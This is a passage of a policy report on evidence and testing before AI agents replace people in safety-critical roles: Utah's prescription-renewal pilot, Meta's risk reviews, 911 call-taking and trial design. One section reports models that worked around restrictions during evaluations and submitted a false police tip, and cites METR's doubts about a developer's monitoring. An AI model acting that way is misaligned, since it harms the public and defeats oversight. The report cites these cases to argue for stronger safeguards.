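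The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although it is titled a draft, includes Doctronic's proposal. The company pointed out that all but five of Utah's counties had a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. It argued that prescription renewals take up doctors' time and that patients who run out of medicine become sicker. Doctronic also sells video visits with doctors and hopes its AI will handle a significant share of routine care.

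Researchers had measured the harm from missed medication, but nobody had shown that AI renewals would reduce it. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* acknowledged that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. By this report's definition, the need is only partly demonstrated.

Utah's licensing division agreed that for 12 months it would not enforce its rules on unlawful conduct, which include unlicensed practice, against prescription renewals handled by the AI. It also agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on such a renewal. Patients can still sue. The state cannot waive federal law, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the Food and Drug Administration had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

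The original plan had three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor would review every decision before the prescription reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors would review every decision afterwards. In the last phase, they would review only 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, although a doctor's name would be on each one.

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a study, co-written by both of its chief executives, of 500 urgent-care video and phone consultations. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of cases, and the treatment plans agreed in 99.2 per cent. These results are encouraging, but diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a drug someone has taken for years is still suitable.

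The pilot has produced more relevant evidence. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two supported renewal in 97 per cent of cases. When the AI declined to renew, doctors thought it had been too cautious 31 per cent of the time.

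The doctors judged these renewals from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, or a patient misunderstood a question, the doctor might see nothing wrong. So high agreement shows that the AI and the doctors draw similar conclusions from the same record, but it is much weaker evidence that the record is complete. The state has started an independent review of the company's data.

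*Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide presentation to the medical board, reported that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The comparison is useful because doctors often disagree about borderline cases, but it does not measure how often either the AI or a doctor renews a drug that then harms the patient.

If reviewers found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent under the zero-event rule. At 100,000 renewals a year, that rate would mean 1,200 serious errors.

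The state has since tightened the requirement. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can move to the second phase. This prevents a good record with allergy pills from counting as evidence about blood thinners. The same 1.2 per cent statistical limit still applies to each group, however.

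#### The doctors' objections

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members complained that they learned of the agreement only after the system was running. They argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, because a patient may need a different dose or have developed a side effect. The American College of Physicians (ACP) added that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Noticing this would be a form of human recovery.

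Doctronic's best reply is that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, an AI that asks eight sets of questions might catch more problems than a busy doctor who approves the request between appointments. Nobody has published a count of the problems doctors catch during ordinary renewals in Utah, so it is hard to tell which side is right. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered a similar comparison in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which examined whether the AI should need access to patients' health records, given how little information doctors sometimes have when they renew a prescription.

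The state refused to suspend the pilot. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. Having a doctor approve every renewal is a good answer to concerns about the first phase, but the doctors' strongest objections are to the later phases. The state has since formed a working group with the board.

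#### Where the pilot stands

Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents in the first three months. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, though officials thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state has also removed the headache drug butalbital and the irregular heartbeat drug flecainide from the list.

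The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026. The state can extend it, but under its published guidance an extension requires a new decision.

Utah has meanwhile approved more pilots, for prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two of these go further than Doctronic's pilot, because the AI assesses a patient's condition and recommends treatment. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reported that all three could eventually operate without human review. When the state approved them, the published results from Doctronic's pilot still came only from renewals that doctors had checked.

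### Product risk reviews at Meta

Before Meta changes Instagram or Facebook, it reviews whether the change could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread dangerous content. The reviewers' work is only indirectly safety-critical, but a mistake can affect billions of people at once.

In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision listing the risks and what it had to do about them. The team would then confirm that it had met the requirements. Human review would remain available but no longer be the default. The documents also showed that Meta was considering automating reviews on sensitive subjects, including risks to young people and the safety of AI itself.

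Meta answered that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still assess new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. This could be a sensible division of work, since many product changes are trivial, but its safety depends on sorting decisions correctly by risk. If a team describes a risky feature as a routine update, the case may never reach someone who would have recognised the danger.

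In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. In an internal memo quoted in the press, it attributed the cuts to progress with automation and claimed that the new process was more accurate and reliable. The press accounts gave no error rates to support this claim. Testing it would require data on how often auditors overturned automated approvals and how serious the missed risks were. Former reviewers could have helped find such cases, so cutting their jobs also made the automated decisions harder to check.

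### Emergency calls, air traffic and industrial plants

Emergency call centres have begun by automating less urgent calls. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that more than a dozen American 911 centres were using a voice agent from the company Aurelian on their non-emergency lines, where people report noise or badly parked cars. The agent transfers the caller to a dispatcher if it recognises an emergency. The main motive is a shortage of dispatchers.

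A caller with an emergency may ring the wrong line, or be too frightened to say plainly what is happening. Suppose one call in 200 is really an emergency. A trial of 1,000 calls would then include only about five, and even if the agent caught them all, it might still miss up to 45 per cent of emergencies in the long run. How much the trial shows about this risk depends on the number of hidden emergencies, which is far smaller than the number of calls.

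Air traffic control has moved more slowly. In Britain's Project Bluebird, the air traffic company NATS and its academic partners have trained AI agents to direct simulated aircraft in a digital copy of English airspace. The agents' mistakes there endanger nobody, so researchers can collect evidence before controllers give up any work.

In December 2025, American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, with partners in several other countries, published guidance on AI in power stations, waterworks and factories. They advised that large language models, the technology behind most AI agents, should almost certainly not make safety decisions there. Plant operators can still use such models to summarise maintenance records or help staff find a fault.

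### Why evidence about AI ages or misleads

Current AI models could probably do large parts of many safety-critical jobs well. An employer still needs evidence about how a particular system performs in a particular role, and this is harder to keep up to date than evidence about an aircraft.

#### Model changes

The Swedish trial enrolled its first patients in 2021 and published its main result in 2026. It used version 1.7 of the screening software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on mammograms that had already been read. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, the figure barely changed, from 45.0 to 44.5 per cent.

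An update can also make a system less cautious. After Doctronic's doctors judged some refusals unnecessary, one of its chief executives told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would help patients whom the AI had wrongly refused, but it could also lead the AI to approve renewals it had been right to refuse. The earlier agreement rate was measured before any such change.

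#### Tests that differ from the job

Developers usually test models on questions that have known answers and include all the necessary information. But a patient renewing a prescription may photograph an old bottle or forget to mention a new drug. A model can score very well on medical questions and still omit the one question that matters for this patient. Doctronic's urgent-care study had real patients, but it tested a different decision from whether to renew a prescription.

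#### Errors that copies share

Suppose an AI overlooks a drug interaction that affects one patient in 2,000. A review of 250 patients has an 88 per cent chance of including no such cases. If the AI then handles prescription renewals for 200,000 people, it will make the mistake for about 100 of them.

Doctronic's safeguards include a second language model that reviews every conversation, but it may fail in the same cases as the first, as two versions of a program can. To find out how much protection the second model adds, the company would have to test it on errors that the first actually makes.

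#### Behaviour outside the test

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The software found more cancers than the first human reader and passed a non-inferiority test for false alarms with a 5 per cent margin. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites while radiologists still made every decision, so it didn't affect anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that the researchers had to reset the score at which the software flagged a scan.

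AI agents can also affect the real world during a test. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Philadelphia's police objected that the false tip had taken two months to be detected and reported.

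Many safeguards, including Utah's, rely on the agent to stop and call a person when it reaches a limit. Anthropic's report is evidence that a capable agent sometimes continues instead, and that even its developer may take weeks to notice. These incidents do not show that an AI renewing prescriptions would behave the same way.

#### Safety arguments that depend on weakness

Anthropic had also claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods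 would detect the risk if it were higher.

METR was judging the risk of catastrophe, and a model that is far from able to cause one can still make dangerous mistakes with prescriptions. But METR's reasoning matters for any role. If a system is safe mainly because it cannot do much, each improvement in its abilities weakens the safety argument. An employer who updates the model to get better work would then need a new argument, even if the old model had caused no problems.

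METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Hospitals and regulators that buy AI systems usually have to rely on what the developer publishes.

### Why falling prices increase the pressure

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. Benchmark prices leave out insurance, engineering and the cost of mistakes, so the cost of automating a whole job will fall more slowly. But a task that is too expensive to automate this year may be cheap to automate next year, whether or not anyone has found a safety problem with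 the people who do it.

Cheaper AI also makes human review look more expensive by comparison. Suppose an AI prescription renewal costs 50 cents and a doctor's review of it costs $4, so the review accounts for 89 per cent of the total. If the AI's price falls 13-fold, to about 4 cents, the review accounts for 99 per cent. The company can then save far more by dropping the review than by finding a cheaper model.

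The same fall in prices lets a developer test a system on many more simulated patients for the same money, and repeat the tests after every update. But doctors still have to judge a sample of real cases, and researchers still have to wait to see which patients come to harm. The Swedish researchers needed about 53,000 women in each group and two years of follow-up to rule out a 20 per cent increase in interval cancers.

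## What tests should an AI agent pass before it replaces a person?

American emergency centres have so far given AI agents mainly their least urgent calls. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42 per cent of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 professionals who responded wanted AI to start with routine work, such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace people.

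Suppose one centre wants to go further and replace its night-shift emergency call-takers with an AI agent. In this invented example, the centre answers 50,000 calls a year at night. Its call-takers dangerously *under-triage* 0.1 per cent of them, giving a life-threatening emergency too low a priority 50 times a year. The agent would question callers, set priorities, send ambulances and give first-aid instructions, with no person listening in.

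The centre should take nine steps, each of which has an earlier case behind it.

| Step | Case behind it |
|---|---|
| 1. Measure the safety need and the present error rate | American investigators counted preventable train accidents for decades before Congress required automatic braking |
| 2. List everything the person does, including recoveries | Two captains kept the Tarnfjord and the Wellamo from colliding, which accident statistics would not show |
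| 3. Compare replacement with assistance, more staff and simpler automation | A working alarm might have woken the officer of the NCL Salten |
| 4. Fix the standard and the margin in advance | The 1981 Task Force went from "statistically indistinguishable" to "at least as safe" |
| 5. Give independent assessors the design details | Manufacturers did not give EASA's researchers details of key eMCO systems |
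| 6. Move from tests to silent running, supervised use and gradual withdrawal | Norwegian ship operators removed one post at a time |
| 7. Set stopping rules | Knight Capital had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect its system |
| 8. Keep the means to reverse the decision | Airlines could not quickly bring flight engineers back to aircraft with no seat for them |
| 9. Retest after every change to the model | Knight moved part of its code in 2005 and never retested the function that failed in 2012 |

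### What is wrong with the night shift?

The managers may say that they cannot fill night shifts, but this is a safety need only if they can show that callers wait too long or that tired staff make more mistakes. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, a study of telephone triage in England, provides some evidence that nights are worse. Among calls that a clinician had assessed for a second time, the odds of under-triage were about 1.7 times as high between midnight and 6 a.m., judging by which patients went into hospital within 24 hours. The odds varied far more between individual clinicians, by a factor of 8 or 16 across the middle 95 per cent of them, depending on the definition of under-triage.

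The centre therefore needs figures for its own night shift, and it must define "dangerous" before counting. *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system* compared the priority that dispatchers gave each call with what paramedics found. Under-triage exceeded 10 per cent for heart problems and overdoses, while over-triage exceeded 90 per cent for back pain and falls. Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025), in *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error*, replied that the study had counted three different priority levels as "urgent". They work for the organisation that maintains the dispatch system, so they have an interest in its reputation, but error rates do depend heavily on how researchers group the calls. AI triage has the same problem. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found under-triage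 rates from 2 to 17.2 per cent, and the lowest may reflect a narrower definition.

Setting a call's priority is only part of the job. *DispatchMAS*, a study that simulated emergency calls, describes call-takers coping with ambiguous symptoms, many languages and distressed callers. Call-takers also ring back when a line goes dead and notice when an address can't be right. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) reports that when a newspaper headline suggested AI would answer New Orleans's 911 calls, one reader wondered what would happen to a caller who pretends to order a pizza because they can't speak openly.

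For a few months, call-takers could log each time they rescued a call in this way, and reviewers could listen to a random sample of calls to find rescues that nobody logged. Without this log, the centre could estimate how many errors the agent would remove but not how many it would add.

### Could the call-takers stay?

Using software to assist call-takers instead of replacing them does not always help. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* describes a randomised trial covering 5,242 emergency calls, in which software listened in and could alert the dispatcher to a suspected cardiac arrest. The software alone recognised 85.0 per cent of arrests, compared with 77.5 per cent for dispatchers working as usual. But dispatchers who received its alerts did not do significantly better in the trial than those who did not (93.1 per cent against 90.5).

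These percentages come from *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026), a review of 18 studies. Only 17.8 per cent of the software's alerts were real arrests, so a centre that let it decide alone and acted on every alert would respond to more than four false alarms for each real arrest. In the other randomised trial in the review, software helped staff rank patients when ambulances were scarce. The share of correct choices rose from 62.5 to 68.3 per cent, though the reviewers judged the trial to be at high risk of bias.

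Simpler automation might free enough staff to cover the nights. CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026) reports that an AI call-taker in Lake County, Indiana, handled more than 35,000 calls within months. Salt Lake County's centre planned to start using a similar agent on 4 December 2026 while trained dispatchers kept answering 911 calls, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*. A centre that is considering replacing its night call-takers could also raise night pay or share night calls with a neighbouring centre. If one of these options covers the nights, the case for replacing the call-takers depends on cost, and the managers should say so.

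### How many calls would a trial need?

Suppose the centre will accept a rise in dangerous under-triage of at most 0.02 percentage points, or 10 more cases a year. In a non-inferiority test, the agent passes only if the data rule out a rise that large. The number of calls needed in each group, n, depends on the present error rate, p, and the margin, d.

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

n = 6.18 × 2 × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.0002² ≈ 309,000

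The first number in the brackets, 1.645, comes from using a one-sided 5 per cent test, in which an agent that is worse than the call-takers by exactly the margin has a 5 per cent chance of passing. The second, 0.842, comes from requiring that an agent exactly as good as the call-takers have an 80 per cent chance of passing.

With two groups, the trial needs about 618,000 calls, which would take this centre more than 12 years. The developer would have replaced the agent many times by then. A wider margin would shorten the trial but could let a worse agent pass.

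| Margin (percentage points) | Additional dangerous errors a year at the margin | Calls in each group | Length of trial at 50,000 calls a year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.02 | 10 | 309,000 | 12 years |
| 0.05 | 25 | 49,000 | 2 years |
| 0.10 | 50 | 12,000 | 6 months |

The widest margin would make the trial practical, but the trial could then rule out only a doubling of dangerous errors. The centre should not choose a margin just because it has enough data for it.

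The centre could instead run the original trial jointly with others. Twenty-five centres of the same size could finish it in about six months if they all used the same version of the agent. Each should compare the agent with its own call-takers, because in the English study the odds of under-triage at one service were about seven times those at another.

The agent and the call-taker could also assess the same calls, so that each call counts for both groups. That halves the total to 309,000. If half of the call-takers' errors occur on calls that the agent also gets wrong, about 155,000 calls are enough, since only the calls on which they differ help to tell them apart. Dangerous under-triage can happen only on life-threatening calls. If these make up one call in 20, assessors can play the agent only those calls, or about 7,750 recordings, though they would need hospital records to identify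 them.

A short trial can be enough if the agent is much better than people. If it made half as many dangerous errors as the call-takers, it would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of passing a trial with the original margin and about 19,000 calls in each group. The centre could run that trial by itself in nine months. If the agent is only about as good as the call-takers and no other centre will join the trial, the centre can't show that the agent meets the margin and should keep its night shift.

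### What should assessors see, and who should they be?

Assessors need to know which model the agent uses, what instructions and tools it has, how it performed in every test, and how it has failed before. They can check this information against existing frameworks, but each framework leaves important decisions to someone else.

UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023), is an American standard for driverless vehicles that requires a safety case. It assumes that nobody supervises the vehicle in normal operation, which makes it a useful model for replacing people in other jobs. The developer needs an independent assessor but can use one of its own employees, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors. The assessor mainly checks that the safety case is complete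 and traceable, and the developer doesn't have to show the case to anyone outside the company. The standard describes its requirements as necessary "but possibly not sufficient".

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's method, which covers the machine-learning part of a system from its safety requirements and training data to its deployment. It calls for evidence that the model was verified independently of its development. It suggests an existing system as one possible basis for the acceptance threshold, but someone else has to set that threshold before the method begins. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports uses of the method in healthcare, cars and aerospace. The 2021 guidance is mainly about models trained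 on labelled examples before use, such as image classifiers, and an agent that holds conversations and dispatches ambulances can fail in many more ways than those models can.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents directly. It offers templates for safety cases and proposes that government bodies or accredited outsiders validate them. It also points out that the argument that an AI system is "no worse than baseline" is weak if nobody ever certified the baseline, which could well be true of the night shift. A template can help the centre organise its argument, but the centre still has to measure its call-takers' errors and choose the margin.

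The EU's AI Act is the only one of these frameworks with the force of law. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples for emergency calls. Software that ranks calls by urgency, or that listens for signs of an emergency and advises the call-taker, is high-risk, but software that only transcribes is not. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records, make human oversight possible and monitor the system after release. However, developers of emergency-call systems assess their own compliance, and the Act does not require them to show that the system does as well as the people it replaces.

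The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to emergency-call systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A public emergency centre that installed an agent in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before having to comply.

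### From simulated calls to an empty room

Simulated calls should come first, since they endanger nobody. Actors or other AI systems can play callers who whisper, panic, give the wrong address or change language halfway through. In the review by Lee, Kim and Chang, one cardiac-arrest detector tended to miss cases in which callers described symptoms misleadingly, said the patient was breathing normally or struggled with the language, so the simulations should probably concentrate on such calls. None of the 11 studies in the review that developed a prediction model had tested it on independent data from elsewhere. Today's agents are much more capable than most of the systems in the review, but they also need to be tested on such data.

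Next, the agent listens silently to live calls while the call-taker makes every decision. Hawkins and colleagues call this a shadow deployment. It exposes the agent to real accents, bad lines and busy nights at no risk to callers. But the agent hears only answers to the call-taker's questions, so this stage doesn't test how well it asks its own.

In supervised use, the agent talks to the caller while a call-taker listens and can take over at once. Reviewers should study every takeover and judge what would have happened without it. The listener's attention will fade, as Bainbridge warned, so shifts should be short, and the centre could add unannounced simulated calls with deliberate errors to test whether the listener catches them. The results measure how the agent and the listener perform together, so they can't justify removing the listener all at once.

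The centre can then withdraw people gradually, for example by having one person listen to two calls at a time, then five, and finally keeping someone only on standby. It should compare each stage with the original night shift, not just the previous stage, because several small losses could otherwise add up unnoticed.

### When to stop

An agent as good as the call-takers would make about four dangerous errors a month. If the centre suspended the agent after any month with ten or more, it would suspend such an agent by chance about once every eight years. The rule would take three months on average to catch an agent that made twice as many errors as the call-takers, but two and a half years to catch one that made 20 per cent more, which is the increase the 0.02-point margin represents. The monthly count therefore protects mainly against large failures, and the centre would still need the trial.

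Some events should stop the agent immediately, such as a failure to connect a caller who asks for a person. The telephone system should control this handover, because an agent may work around a restriction instead of stopping, as Anthropic's models sometimes did.

A stopping rule works only if people are available to take the calls when the agent is switched off. The centre would need to keep enough trained call-takers, perhaps by having the day staff work some nights, and to practise by switching the agent off without warning. Neighbouring centres could promise to help, but if they use the same agent, one fault could disable it at every centre on the same night. Keeping staff in reserve will use up part of the savings, and the managers should include that cost when they compare the alternatives.

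### When the model changes

A centre that rents its agent may not control which model the agent runs on. Lee, Zhu and colleagues warn that outside suppliers can update a model without notice, so the version in use may no longer be the one that passed the tests. The centre's contract should let it keep the tested version until it has checked the new one. It can't put off updates forever, because old versions may have faults or security holes that only an update will fix.

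Hawkins and colleagues require the same deployment process for an update as for the first release. The centre could start by running the new version on its whole library of recorded calls overnight and having people examine each decision that changed. A new greeting might need no further testing. A new underlying model should go back to silent running, even if its average score is higher, because it may fail on different calls.

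Performance can also decline when the model stays the same. Dispatch rules change, new drugs appear and the mix of callers shifts, so the centre has to keep measuring it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that in established industries, a safety case keeps developing throughout the system's life. The AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them, and the European Commission must publish a template for their monitoring plans by September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

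### When nobody else can answer

Sometimes the alternative to an AI agent is a call that nobody is free to answer. New Orleans has used AI for such calls for about two years. TechSpot reported that the system can step in only when every call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. If the caller is reporting something else, the system transfers the call to a person.

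In such cases, the agent has to be better than no answer, a much lower standard. Suppose that another 1,000 night callers a year give up because nobody answers, and that 10 of them come to the kind of harm that dangerous under-triage causes. An agent that makes dangerous errors on 0.5 per cent of calls makes them five times as often as the call-takers do. If it answered only those 1,000 calls, it would cut the harm from 10 cases to 5, but if it answered all 51,000, the total would rise from 60 cases to 255.

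Evidence that an agent is better than nothing supports using it only where no person is available. Even then, the staff shortage could become permanent, because a centre has less reason to recruit once an agent answers its overflow calls. A regulator could approve the agent for a fixed period, require the centre to publish how often the agent answers calls, and refuse to renew the approval if the centre has stopped trying to fill its posts.

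### Better on average, worse for some callers

An agent may make fewer errors than people but make them on calls a person would handle easily. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* notes that the wording of a question and medically irrelevant details can influence a language model's clinical decisions. Call-takers have biases too, but the phrasing of a sentence would rarely determine whether they send help.

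Suppose that 5,000 of the 50,000 callers do not speak the local language well. Call-takers make 5 dangerous errors with them and 45 with everyone else, while the agent makes 15 with them and 10 with everyone else. The agent halves the total from 50 to 25 but triples the risk for the people who already find it hardest to be understood. It would easily pass the overall trial, and the centre would miss the problem unless it had planned to report this group's results separately.

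Rejecting the agent outright would mean 25 more dangerous errors a year. The best option is to send these callers to a person, which would bring the total down to about 15. That works only if the telephone system can recognise them early in the call. If it can't, a rule based on total harm would accept the agent and a rule that protects each group would reject it. The centre should have chosen between those rules before it saw the results. Some failures will follow no pattern anyone can spot in advance, and the centre has to rely on supervised use and the stopping rules for those.

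### Does the procedure favour the status quo?

The centre has to prove its case before it changes anything, so the usual objections to a strict burden of proof apply. The English clinicians varied so much that some people now doing similar work might fail a test like the agent's. If the agent would halve dangerous errors, each year of testing allows 25 errors that it could have prevented. The cost of a trial might also deter a small centre from ever trying an agent.

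These objections are fair, but the centre can require less proof when a mistake would do less harm and the decision is easier to undo. An agent that takes complaints about parked cars needs a much shorter trial, provided it reliably passes on emergencies, because staff can go back to answering those calls the same day. The centre needs to complete the full procedure before dismissing the night shift, because an error can kill someone and training replacements takes months.

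The centre can use a promising agent for overflow calls, or as a second listener, while the trial continues. Measuring the night shift may also show that a few call-takers or a few kinds of call account for most of the errors, and the centre could start fixing these problems straight away. A national regulator could organise one trial for many centres, so that a small centre would only have to check that the results hold for its own callers.
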